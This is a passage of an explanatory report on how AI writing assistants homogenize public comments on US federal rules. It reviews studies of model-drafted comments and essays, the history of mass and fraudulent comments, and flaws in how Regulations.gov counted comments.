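# AI-homogenized public comments and how agencies weigh them

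## What public comments are for and how agencies handle them

Before a US federal agency issues a regulation, it usually has to publish a draft, invite anyone to comment on it in writing, and consider the comments. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking. Some people now write their comments with AI assistants built on large language models. When many people use the same few assistants, comments from strangers may become more alike in wording, argument, stance or structure, which researchers call homogenization. Homogenization makes it harder for an agency to work out how many people it has heard from and what they know.

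Suppose an agency proposes to let trains carry liquefied natural gas through more towns. Six thousand people who live near the tracks object, and each independently asks a chatbot to write a letter and submits the result. The official who opens the file finds thousands of polite letters about accident risk, the cost of training firefighters and the short comment period, mostly in that order. They look like the work of a campaign, although nobody organized one. One resident knows that the road crossing beside the school floods every spring, but her letter may not mention it, depending on what she typed and what the chatbot did with it.

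The example is hypothetical, but chatbots do write this way. In *Robotic rulemaking*, a Brookings essay from ChatGPT's first months, researchers describe asking the chatbot for several paragraphs opposing a Department of Labor proposal. It produced text comparable to a campaign letter and, when asked, easily turned it into a letter of support.

### The procedure and who may take part

The procedure comes from section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), now in Title 5 of the U.S. Code. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice gives the legal authority for the rule and either its terms or a description of the issues. Since 2023 it has also had to include the web address of a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. The agency must then let "interested persons" submit "written data, views, or arguments".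 After considering the relevant material, it issues the final rule with a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Congress exempted some subjects, including military and foreign affairs, grants, and contracts. An agency can also skip the comment stage for good cause, as in an emergency.

In practice "interested persons" means anyone, and they may comment on any part of a proposal, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). Agencies typically allow 30 to 60 days for comments, and sometimes 180 or more for a complex rule. They keep the proposal, the comments, the supporting documents and eventually the final rule in a public file called the docket.

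The Office of the Federal Register states that an agency may not base a final rule on the number of comments in favor over the number against. It has to reason from the whole record, which includes scientific data and expert opinion as well as comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both handled public comments in federal jobs, observe in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the APA does not require agencies to consider volume at all. Many commenters nevertheless believe they are voting. In its announcement of a panel on *public input in agency rulemaking*, the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, described a "major disconnect" between a public that tends to see commenting as a vote and regulators who want technical information.

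Neither statement forbids officials to notice how many people commented. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is an independent federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. A footnote in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) expressly sets aside the question of what consideration, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments.

Agencies have reasons beyond the statute not to decide by the number of comments on each side. Commenters choose themselves, so, as the Brookings researchers point out, they are not a representative sample of the population. Farina and co-authors (2013) argued that rulemaking gets its legitimacy from open, reasoned deliberation, and that the preferences people express in mass comments may be good enough for deciding an election but not for making a rule.

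### Three uses of a comment

If comments are not votes, an agency can still use them in at least three ways, and similar wording affects each differently.

An agency can learn something new from public comments. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, assembled 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026 and estimate that about 30% of commenters bring specialized knowledge. They also matched comments to provisions in final rules. Agencies had directly taken up the wording of about 11% of the comments matched to provisions they modified and 26% of those matched to provisions they newly added. A language model did the labelling, and these two percentages exclude provisions that agencies left unchanged, but they are good evidence that commenters' words reach the law.

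When comments serve to inform officials, repetition is mostly harmless, because an official needs to hear about a flooded crossing only once. The harm comes if an AI assistant replaces that detail with a general paragraph on safety, or if the detail survives but nobody reads far enough to find it because the first hundred letters were alike.

Comments also raise points that the agency must answer on the record. Courts have held that agencies must consider and respond to significant comments, meaning those that raise a point that could change the rule if true. In *Ticking the Boxes*, a 2026 post on AI and the APA, Aida explains the purpose of this duty: people who have to defend their position in writing sometimes find the gap in it. One letter is enough to trigger the duty, so the agency owes the six thousand residents the same answer on firefighter training that it would owe one of them.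 Similar wording does little harm here unless it causes the agency to overlook an unusual objection among the usual ones. But if an objection is missing from every letter because no assistant proposed it, the agency has no duty to answer it.

The third use, as a sign of public feeling, is the most vulnerable. Marcum and Paine say a large total can be a "social barometer" but warn that it may mask the few comments with substantive information. Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge defended this use more strongly in ProMarket, arguing that if millions of people decide a policy deserves their attention, "that is real information", and that political appointees and members of Congress care about popularity even where agency experts do not. Feld's evidence is that several large internet providers spent over $8 million to flood a 2017 proceeding with supportive comments. Public Knowledge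 opposed the providers in that proceeding, but their spending is hard to explain if the number of comments has no influence.

Comments are a useful measure of public opinion only if the official can tell how many people are behind them. If six thousand residents each decide to object and use the same AI assistant to write their letters, an official may mistake the letters for one campaign's template and discount those separate decisions. The official may also make the opposite mistake, since one organizer with a chatbot can produce six thousand letters that look like the work of separate people. Even an official who counts the people correctly might misread their reasons. If every letter lists firefighter training second, that may reflect how the assistant tends to write more than what worries the residents.

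### From receipt to response

Agency staff usually receive the comments, count them, group the duplicates, check the senders, sort the remaining comments, weigh them and respond, in that order. The details vary by agency, and some of the steps overlap.

Over 200 agencies receive comments through Regulations.gov, a shared federal website. By Marcum and Paine's count, another 129 do not participate, and a few, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), run their own systems. Staff post the comments to the docket but redact some, so the published total, which the press reports, may differ from the number people sent. Comments have become harder to manage as yearly volume on Regulations.gov has passed a million.

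Some agencies use software to group identical comments and near-duplicates so that staff don't have to read the same letter thousands of times. Near-duplicates differ only by small edits, such as a new opening line or the name of a town. Comparing strings of words works well on these comments but badly on letters that make the same argument in different words. For those, analysts can use embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The analyst then decides how similar the lists must be for two comments to be grouped together.

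That decision can go wrong in two ways. A missed duplicate is when staff treat versions of one campaign's text as separate comments. The Brookings researchers expected more of these because an AI tool can express a campaign's single idea in many ways. A wrong merge is when staff treat separate people's comments as copies of one text, as could happen to the residents by the railway. A looser standard of similarity reduces missed duplicates but produces more wrong merges. The harm from a wrong merge depends on what staff do next. If they read one representative letter and set the other 5,999 aside, they won't learn about the flooded crossing.

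Checking senders means finding out whether the person named on a comment exists and sent it. This matters most when the comment's value depends on who sent it. For example, an account of a dangerous crossing is more useful from someone who drives over it every day, but much less so if someone made up that driver.

Agencies then sort the comments, usually by topic or by the provision at issue. Claims are a more useful unit for this than whole letters. A claim is one specific statement about something the rule does or should do, and a single comment may contain several. Spangher and colleagues used a language model to extract 13.6 million claims from their collection, and they note that at least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to support comment analysis.

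Weighing comments requires judgment about evidence and argument, and similar comments complicate it. One way to express the difficulty is the effective number of comments, which is the number of independent comments that would carry as much information as a larger set of correlated ones. This number depends on what the comments are used to show. The six thousand letters may represent close to six thousand independent decisions to oppose the rule, but very few independent judgments that firefighter training is the second most serious problem.

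Finally, the agency responds in the explanatory text it publishes with the final rule. Staff normally answer by issue, with one reply covering everyone who raised it. How responsive an agency looks therefore depends on whether one counts individual comments or clusters of similar ones. Spangher and colleagues linked about 18% of all comments to an agency response, but 27% to 87% of clusters, depending on the agency. Aida worries that if agencies also hand this last step to AI, a model could draft fluent replies to fluent letters, possibly without anyone at the agency having read even the best letters in full.

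### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

Agencies were dealing with unusual comments long before chatbots. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report that seven scholars prepared for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), distinguishes three kinds. Mass comments arrive in much larger numbers than an agency usually gets. Within this group, the report concentrates on mass comment campaigns, in which an organization gets many people to submit identical or nearly identical text. Computer-generated comments are written and submitted by software, without the need for a human. Falsely attributed comments, which the report also calls fraudulent or "malattributed", carry the names of people who did not submit them.

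The three kinds can overlap, and all of them appeared in the FCC's 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, the rules on how internet providers treat traffic. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), the journal version of the study, reports that almost 22 million comments arrived before the deadline and another three million after it. Only about 6% were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second. The New York Attorney General found that millions were filed under false identities, over seven million of them by a single submitter.

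The scholars nonetheless concluded that such comments were not a crisis "at this time". They relied in part on 2020 interviews with staff at four agencies and at the office that runs the government's docket system, and they did not present the interviews as a representative sample. The conclusion also predates ChatGPT. The Brookings researchers, one of whom had worked on the ACUS study, thought generative AI might overturn it, because false comments could now appear to offer evidence, while earlier ones offered only sentiment. In ProMarket, Feld criticized a draft of the report for grouping real people's form letters with forgeries, arguing that this invites agencies to discount both. In April 2026, ACUS sought consultants for a new project on processing public comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026).

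An AI-drafted comment is one written wholly or largely by an AI assistant. Some are sent by real people who asked for them, read them and agree with them, as the resident by the railway did. Her letter is hard to place in the 2021 scheme. It is not falsely attributed, because she sent it herself under her own name. It is a mass comment by volume, because it is one of a very large number of similar letters, but no organization wrote a template or recruited her, so an official would find no campaign behind the letters.

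Whether her letter counts as "computer-generated" depends on the definition. The scholars had in mind software that both writes and submits comments, but she submitted hers herself. The recommendations ACUS adopted that June defined the category by text alone, as comments whose "substantive content" came from software rather than from humans. Under that definition, her letter qualifies if she typed only "object to this rule", but not if she typed three sentences about the crossing and the assistant tidied them up, because the substance is then hers. The two letters could look much the same.

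Calling her letter computer-generated could also have legal consequences that don't fit her case. ACUS raised the possibility that computer-generated comments fall outside the APA's provision for "interested persons". That doubt is sensible for a script that files letters on nobody's behalf, but she lives beside the line and has an interest of her own. As the Brookings researchers read the Act, it requires only that the commenter be a person, no matter who or what drafted the comment, and they could not see what an agency should do with the knowledge that a chatbot had helped. It would help the official more to know which claims she brought and which the assistant supplied, but the letter alone does not reveal that.

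## How AI assistants change what commenters write

Letters from strangers can be alike in wording, arguments, stance (both the side a writer takes and how firmly), and structure, such as giving the position first, then the reasons, then a request. Letters that are alike in one way may differ in another. For example, two residents by the railway may both oppose the gas trains for entirely different reasons.

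No single study covers wording, arguments, stance and structure in comments that real people wrote with AI assistants. The best field evidence on wording comes from *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), which followed the petition site Change.org as it added an AI writing tool. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares the arguments, stance and structure of human and AI essays. Spangher and colleagues compared the arguments and stances in real comments on federal rules with those that models produced. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examines wording and stance in essays that a model had edited or helped to write.

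The studies also differ in how much a person contributed. Some models wrote without a person's input, while others worked from a sketch of a writer's views, corrected a finished draft or responded to a live user. That difference matters a great deal for the resident with the flooded crossing, who knows something no model could supply.

### What models write with nobody behind them

Spangher and colleagues ran the largest test on real regulations, using their DOCKET collection, which combines Regulations.gov with 15 other federal systems and covers 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. Language models extracted claims from the comments and broke each rule into provisions, single statements of what someone must, may or must not do, so that the researchers could match each claim to the provisions it addresses. The researchers grouped near-identical comments first, so the largest campaign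 they found on Regulations.gov, about 98,000 copies of a text about national monuments, counts once. They got usable text from about 71% of the comments on Regulations.gov, and they have not yet matched claims at the FCC, which accounts for 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments.

DOCKET gives an idea of how much variety in commenters' concerns AI assistants could reduce. Economic cost was the main concern in 63% of industry claims, and legal authority was the main concern in 67% of claims from law firms. Labor unions wrote most often about safety (39%). Individuals' concerns varied widely, and the most common was environmental harm (35%).

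The researchers built their test, DOCKETBench, from the 558 dockets that had between 5 and 100 proposed provisions and at least three matched claims. They gave the provisions to five models, three from OpenAI and two from Meta, and asked each what comments the public was likely to submit. A program found the three human claims closest in meaning to each model claim, and another model judged whether any of them made the same point.

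Without personas or other aids, 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a human claim. Most of the rest made a new point about a subject that commenters had raised. The overlap was much greater in lines of argument and habits of style, such as appealing to what Congress intended or citing market trends. When the models wrote full comments, 65% to 82% of these also appeared in human comments on the same rule.

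There is no clear threshold for judging a match rate of 18% to 30%, because a person commenting late on the same docket would also make claims nobody else had made. How the claims differed is more useful to examine, so the table compares gpt-5-mini, one of the OpenAI models, with the people who commented on those dockets.

| | Category | gpt-5-mini (% of claims) | Human commenters (% of claims) |
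|---|---|---|---|
| What the claim does | Proposes a change | 85.9 | 43.8 |
| | Opposes | 5.1 | 30.4 |
| | Supports | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| | Gives information | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| | Seeks an exemption | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Type of argument | Procedural | 60.3 | 15.7 |
| | Technical | 16.9 | 22.1 |
| | Legal | 12.4 | 16.2 |
| | Economic | 5.1 | 13.6 |
| | Values | 4.5 | 26.6 |
| | Experience | 0.8 | 5.8 |

The model's comments almost always proposed amendments and almost never expressed outright opposition. Their most common objections were procedural, such as that a provision lacked clarity or that the agency had given too little detail about implementation. Arguments from fairness and other values made up more than a quarter of human claims but were nearly absent from the model's.

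The models also comment more evenly across a docket's provisions, while people concentrate on the few that bother them. Models commented on 78% to 99% of a docket's provisions, depending on the set-up, while human commenters addressed 46%. When the number of claims was left open, gpt-5-mini wrote about 47 per docket, and that number barely changed whether the public had made three claims or 12,857.

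A language model assigned the labels in the table. One of the researchers checked samples from eleven other labeling steps by hand and agreed with 97 of the 102 labels that could be decided, but the researchers have not yet checked these two sets. Errors would have to be far more common in these sets than in the checked samples to explain a 45-point gap in procedural arguments. The gap in claims from experience is smaller in absolute terms and is expected, because a model has never driven over a railway crossing and would have to invent any such experience.

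DOCKETBench is seriously limited as evidence about AI-drafted comments because its models were predicting what the public would say, with no user's view to express. The 5.1% figure does not mean that assistants will decline to oppose a rule, since ChatGPT readily wrote against a Labor Department proposal when the Brookings researchers asked it to. The results apply best to someone who pastes in a proposal, asks for a comment and submits the result unedited. Newer models have also overtaken all five that were tested. Within the test, though, more capable models did not have clearly better match rates, and gpt-5, the strongest of the five, had the lowest.

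When a model and a person made claims about the same point, the researchers also recorded whether the two claims agreed. Four of the five models agreed most often with government commenters, such as state agencies, while gpt-5 agreed most often with industry. Four of the five agreed least often with labor unions. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, agreed with government commenters 47% of the time and with unions 26%, while gpt-5 agreed with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61%. Human commenters agreed with one another 75% of the time.

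The researchers estimate that subject matter explains about half of the gap between unions and other groups. Three quarters of union claims were about safety, while the models' arguments tended to be about procedure and cost, like those of industry and government commenters. The models also produced arguments both for and against the same point more often on union claims (33% of the time) than on other claims (17%).

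This is weaker evidence of a bias against unions than it first appears, because human commenters may not agree with unions much either. In an appendix, Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models were no more opposed to unions than other commenters were, though they had only six pairs of human claims involving unions from within the same dockets for comparison. The models also didn't pass over any group, since each group's share of the matched claims was within a few percent of what a random draw from the docket's commenters would give. Models covered the unions' subjects about as often as other groups' subjects, but more often took the other side.

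### Models resemble one another

The comparisons above are between models and people, but homogenization also depends on how much models resemble each other, because commenters who use rival assistants might get different letters. Kim and colleagues tested this with 195 debates from Room for Debate, a former New York Times feature in which invited writers answered a question in essays of about 350 words. They put the same questions to models from five companies, ran each model several times per question, and picked one representative main argument from those runs.

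The researchers count an argument as unique if no other argument in its group substantially overlaps with it. Larger groups offer more chances of overlap, so they correct for size. For each argument they work out the chance that it would still be unique in a sample of a fixed size, and they average these chances over the group. The chance for a single argument is:

$$p=\prod_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{n-d-k}{n-k}$$

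Here *n* is the number of arguments in the group, *d* is the number of others that overlap with the one being scored, and *m* is the sample size, which is at most five for main arguments. Each fraction is the chance that the next argument drawn doesn't overlap with the one being scored, given that none of the earlier ones did. If two of nine human writers make the same argument, each has a 50% chance of counting as unique in a sample of five. If all five models make the same argument, each scores zero.

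On this measure, 65.3% of human main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same, but another wrote about religious purification and another about how the idea of hygiene varies between cultures.

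The pattern held in longer essays from the magazine Boston Review, at 78.6% for people and 18.4% for models. It also held in the magazine's six most recent forums, a check on whether the models were merely repeating debates from their training data.

About 77% of the models' arguments substantially overlapped with an argument that at least one human writer in the debate had made. That is far above the 18% to 30% in DOCKETBench, most likely because the two studies compare different things. This study compares main arguments, which are broad ("the rule endangers towns along the line"), while DOCKETBench compares claims about single provisions of a regulation, which are narrow. Models seem to find a main argument that some people hold and then support it with details that few people mention.

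Two features of the design probably widen the gap between 65.3% and 3.4%. Editors invited the human writers, presumably in part for their differing views, and ordinary commenters on a rule may repeat each other more. The researchers also reduced each model to one representative argument, which left out any variety between its runs. The 3.4% therefore reflects the typical answers of five assistants, and is less informative about how much thousands of answers from one assistant would vary.

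Stance and structure converged less sharply. In debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of model essays. Model essays more often opened with a direct statement of their position and ended with a proposal. After a paragraph of support, they moved straight to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for human writers, who more often continued developing their support.

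### Asking for variety, or for a point of view

Users can ask an AI assistant for less predictable writing. Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays at once and to vary the claims, reasons and organization as widely as possible. The share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, higher than the human figure.

But the added variety only partly matched the variety in what people had written. A typical model still produced only about half of the distinct human arguments. All five models together produced 98.1% of the arguments that several human writers had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. Between 40% and 52% of the models' varied arguments resembled nothing that any human in the debate had written. An agency would gain little from this variety, because the rare arguments the models missed are the ones it is least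 likely to hear from someone else. A person writing one letter would also seldom ask for nine different ones. The people most likely to want a varied set are campaign organizers trying to hide that their letters are coordinated.

Kim and colleagues' position-guided condition was closer to real use. They gave the model one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymous biography, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. The conclusion was therefore already set, and the researchers looked at the supporting reasons the model chose.

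Among people who made the same main argument, 41.0% of supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% for models given no guidance. When the researchers had one model imitate different writers, the figure averaged 18.4%. These figures come from only 16 debates, since few had enough writers with the same main argument, but a similar subset of Boston Review essays showed a similar gap between people and unguided models.

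Human writers and models also gave different kinds of reasons. One human writer pointed to the flood protection that was missing when Hurricane Sandy struck, and another to password rules that would have prevented data breaches. Models wrote "research indicates" or cited the general principle that crime laboratories should be independent of the police. A resident who tells her assistant only that she opposes the trains because of accident risk will therefore probably get the same supporting paragraphs as her neighbors, and she will have to supply the sentence about the crossing herself.

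Telling a model whom to speak for achieved even less on real rules. Spangher and colleagues wrote seven personas, short descriptions of types of commenters, then ran each one once per docket and pooled the results. The union persona, for example, was to focus on worker safety and jobs and draw on experience at work. With the personas, the models covered 12 to 27 percentage points more of the human claims, but mostly because four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims. The share of model claims that matched a human one changed by at most 2.2 points.

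Giving a model a persona changed the side it took but did not lead it to the concerns of the group it was imitating. For example, gpt-5 agreed with union claims 76% of the time when writing as a government agency and 51% when writing as an individual. A model writing as a union matched real unions' claims only slightly more often than chance, and matched other groups' claims almost as often.

The researchers suggest that the many section numbers and defined terms in a proposed rule pull a model toward the language of the lawyers and officials who wrote similar documents in its training data, and that a one-paragraph persona is too weak to counter this. They did not test this explanation directly, and they note that seven short descriptions are a minimal attempt at steering.

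Another result supports the researchers' view that the models fell short because they lacked information. When gpt-5 could draw on facts taken from human comments in other dockets, its match rate rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, a bigger gain than any persona produced. Instructions alone could do harm. Without being told to cite law, the models cited statutes in 1.0% of claims, compared with 15.9% for people. When told to, they did so in 85.8%, and the researchers think many of those citations were probably invented.

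Companies train models partly on scores that reflect which answers people prefer. Kim and colleagues suspected that these scores reward safe, widely acceptable positions, which would help explain why models favor common arguments. They ran essays through six automatic evaluators. Three were reward models, which learn from people's choices to score a model's answers, and three were language models used as judges. All six more often gave higher marks to essays whose main argument appeared in other essays than to essays with a unique one. This preference appeared in 59% to 75% of debates, depending on the evaluator and on whether people or models had written the essays, and all but the weakest result were statistically significant.

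The evaluators also favored the models' prose. When a human essay and a model essay made the same main argument, five of the six evaluators favored the model's essay in at least 89% of debates. The sixth, which scores creative writing, did not clearly favor either. These results don't prove that training caused the convergence. An argument may also be common because it is good, and the researchers say that a more distinctive argument is not necessarily better.

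### When people write with an assistant

Many commenters will write their own letter and ask the assistant only to tidy it up, which seems the safest use. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after getting feedback from an expert, so the researchers could give three models the same first drafts and feedback and compare the models' revisions with the students'. They gave the models five instructions, including one to make only necessary edits and one to correct only the grammar.

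Embeddings, used to track changes in meaning, showed that the students' revisions changed their essays a little and in many directions. The models made larger changes, all in roughly the same direction, toward a region of the embedding space that no human essay occupied. The shift was largest when a model was asked to complete or expand a draft, but it appeared even with the lightest instructions. When asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, while the students typically changed any part of speech by less than 5%. The loss of pronouns matters in public comments because "I" and "we" usually mark what comes from the writer's own life.

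Some edits changed what the essay argued. One student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model told to correct only the grammar, returned a version in which the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. If the resident's assistant did that to her letter, the agency would receive a claim she had not made under her real name. It is hard to say how common such reversals are, because the researchers illustrate them with examples and their embedding measure does not separate changes of style from changes of meaning. The study also used smaller, cheaper models.

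The same researchers ran a randomized trial in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with a chatbot available. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among participants who let the chatbot write much of the essay than in the group without a chatbot. These heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

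About half of the people with a chatbot used it sparingly, often for information or advice, and their essays looked much like those of people who had none. This is encouraging, but light use may not explain the similarity, because the researchers randomly assigned who got a chatbot while participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong view about money and happiness may have relied on it more, and might have written neutral essays anyway.

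An assistant can also change the writer's own opinion. In an earlier experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. It affected the opinions in their posts and the views they gave in a survey afterwards. Everyday assistants may be less slanted. But an agency would find this kind of influence very hard to correct for, since the commenter may sincerely hold the view by the time the comment arrives.

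These experiments all used essays or posts. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had people write mock public comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model's help. At every level of education, those with help found the writing easier, and reviewers rated their comments higher in quality. However, assisted participants did not report understanding the policy any better, and Arsenault and Kreps write that education remained the strongest predictor of understanding.

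The researchers are cautiously hopeful about AI help, because a less educated commenter whose letter used to look unserious might now get a proper reading. That benefit is a strong reason for agencies not to count AI help against a comment. But if people write better without understanding more, a well-written comment is weaker evidence that its author understands the proposal. The experiment did not directly address whether the assisted comments told agencies anything new, and quality ratings cannot settle that. Participants also reported their own understanding, so the measure would miss anyone who wrongly believed they understood the proposal.

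### A whole platform, before and after

Experiments last about an hour and use paid participants. Change.org petitions are closer to docket comments, because ordinary people write them about causes they chose. In 2023 the site added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that turns a short description of a cause into a draft petition. The tool launched fully in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it reached Australia, and Corpus and colleagues used the delay as a natural experiment.

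The researchers compared the change in petitions in the three countries with the change in Australia over the same weeks, from October 2 to December 15, 2023. Anything that affected all four countries alike, including the general spread of ChatGPT, should cancel out, leaving the effect of having the tool. This method, called difference-in-differences, only works if petitions in the four countries would otherwise have changed in parallel, and the researchers checked that they had done so before the launch. They left out an earlier 26 weeks when the site was testing versions of the tool on some users.

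The researchers measured sameness by embedding every petition and calculating the similarity between every pair that appeared in the same country in the same week, on a scale from -1 to 1. Average similarity had been 0.240 before the tool, and access to it added 0.056, a rise of 23%. The average includes petitions by people who ignored the tool. The researchers estimate that the tool generated over half of the petitions in those eleven weeks, so the petitions it generated were probably more alike than the average.

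Access to the tool also added about 54 words to petitions, which had typically been 110 words long, and raised their reading level by about one and a half school grades, from grade 8. Titles became less specific, with fewer short verbs such as "stop" and "let" and more verbs such as "implement" and "establish".

An embedding reflects subject, meaning and phrasing together, so the rise of 0.056 could come from convergence in any of them. Petitions about unrelated causes might have moved closer because they now shared a tone and vocabulary. The study is strong evidence that a widely used writing tool makes strangers' texts more alike, but weaker evidence that it makes their arguments more alike. The essays that Kim and colleagues studied are better evidence about arguments.

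Independent raters found petitions from after the launch better written and more persuasive, much as reviewers had preferred assisted comments in the mock-comment experiment. But petitions were no more likely to attract a supporter's comment within 30 days (the share fell by 2.5 percentage points, which is within the range of chance) or to reach ten signatures. The number of people starting petitions stayed close to what the researchers had forecast from earlier trends.

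Corpus and colleagues suggest that the tool may have improved the prose without adding substance, that readers may have suspected AI, or that people may have felt less attached to petitions they had not really written and so shared them less. They could not test these explanations with their data.

Some of these petition results apply to regulatory comments better than others. Change.org's AI drafts all came from one model with one set of hidden instructions, while commenters on a rule use whatever assistant they have. That might make comments more varied, although the models from five companies in the essay study did not differ much in their main arguments. Comments in a docket also start out more alike than petitions because they all concern one proposal, so the same tool could increase their similarity by more or less than 0.056. The flat outcomes are the hardest result to apply. A petition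 has to attract strangers after its author posts it, and a lack of commitment would show at that stage, but a commenter's part is usually over once she submits.

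## Counting comments and estimating how many were written with AI

When the resident by the railway submits her letter, the public total on the docket's web page goes up by one. Reporters often quote that total as a measure of public interest. An agency can count the comments it receives, the comments it posts online, or the people those comments represent, and these counts can differ by hundreds of thousands.

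### What a docket total counts

Staff review comments before posting them, so the posted count lags behind submissions while a docket is busy. Some comments are never posted. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *How We Handle Your Comments*, the Service keeps comments from other parts of the Interior Department for internal review. Agencies also withhold a small set, such as comments with confidential business information. Spangher and colleagues note that people can get these only through a Freedom of Information Act request.

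Counting the people who commented is harder, because one submission can represent thousands. Advocacy groups commonly attach a petition to a single comment, and the Fish and Wildlife Service explains that the "Comments Received" total on Regulations.gov counted each signatory separately. When a campaign's letters arrive by mail, staff upload one sample and record how many others came with it.

The website relied on commenters to report the number of signatures on a petition, and until September 2026 it accepted any number up to 999,999. Anyone who attached a file could tick a box to indicate that it held comments from more than one person or entity, then enter a number, which the website added to the docket's total. Marcum and Abigail Haddad, a data engineer, tested this on a Bureau of Land Management notice about wilderness that had 310 comments on the morning of July 16. They submitted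 one comment, entered 999,999, and the next day the website showed over a million (Marcum and Haddad 2026, *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*).

They were investigating the number of comments on a White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposal to give political appointees power over which research the government funds. Many news outlets had already reported 500,000 comments. The docket had more than 98,900 on July 9, according to Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments*. When the comment period closed four days later, the American Institute of Physics' (AIP) science policy news service reported a total of 496,769, of which OMB had posted just over 50,000.

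By October OMB had posted 164,654 comments, about a third of the reported figure. That supports Marcum and Haddad's main point, although their July estimate of about 50,000, the number then online, was too low. Signatures on real petitions could explain some of the remaining gap.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Regulations.gov, removed the question from the form on September 4, 2026. Six days later it relabeled the total as the number of submissions received, including unpublished ones. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, dated the change by comparing archived copies of the site's code. GSA did not correct the old totals. Marcum and Haddad also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules that had closed since January 2025 and found that the received and posted figures mostly matched but differed widely for a few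 rules. The table shows some of the dockets they examined.

| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB grants rule | 496,606 | 164,654 | Numbers typed into the form, perhaps with some real signatures |
| Bureau of Land Management wilderness notice | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly Marcum and Haddad's test |
| Federal Aviation Administration maintenance order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Unproven, but probably a typed number |
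| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | EPA posts one letter for each mass campaign |
| Forest Service proposal | 19,826 | 19,826 | No gap |

The EPA docket closed after the repair, so a large gap can still have a harmless explanation. Counting the people who wrote to EPA about protected waters requires checking the docket's 47 campaign records as well as the total.

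The repair may also create more work for agency staff. One reader who replied to the July post had audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and found that established organizations had not inflated their numbers. The reader's explanation was that they didn't want agencies to catch them lying. The reader argued that if organizations can't report signatures in bulk, they will tell each supporter to file separately, and staff will have more to process. AI assistants strengthen this argument, because each supporter can now easily send a differently worded letter, where staff would once have received a single petition. The reader would allow bulk uploads only from organizations that identify themselves, for example with a tax number.

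### Why a few dockets hold most of the comments

Marcum and Paine found that agencies posted about 46,000 rulemaking comments a year on Regulations.gov from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The earliest figures are rough because agencies joined the site gradually and some uploaded old rules with unreliable dates. But the growth clearly began before chatbots, since the second average was six times the first. The growth also did not come from agencies opening more dockets.

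Most of it came from a small number of dockets that drew very large responses. The data cover 19.77 million comments on 62,432 dockets, or about 317 each, but that average is misleading because the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large dockets account for much of the total. Marcum and Paine found that the distribution roughly follows a power law, in which dockets become rarer by a steady factor each time their size doubles, though another heavy-tailed curve, the lognormal, fits about as well. The tail has grown heavier over time, so dockets with thousands of comments are less rare than they once were.

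Mobilization is the likely reason. Most rules interest only a few specialists, and previous versions of the grants rule drew little attention. The 2026 version alarmed scientists, and groups including the American Physical Society launched tools to help people write comments. A total above 100,000 can then attract press coverage, which may prompt more people to comment.

Measured support for a rule can depend on whether an analyst counts comments or distinct texts. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, analyzed about 51,000 comments that OMB had posted by July 9. About 94% opposed the rule and 6% supported it, but roughly 2,500 of the 2,900 supportive comments were copies of one form letter. If that letter counts once, support drops below 1%.

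The concentration of comments in a few dockets also affects any estimate of AI use. A few dockets where campaigns mobilize commenters could determine how many of the country's comments are AI-drafted, but the available tests cover much smaller dockets.

### What AI detectors have found

An AI detector is a program that scores how likely it is that AI wrote a text. The user, or the company that sells the detector, picks a threshold, and the detector flags any text that scores above it.

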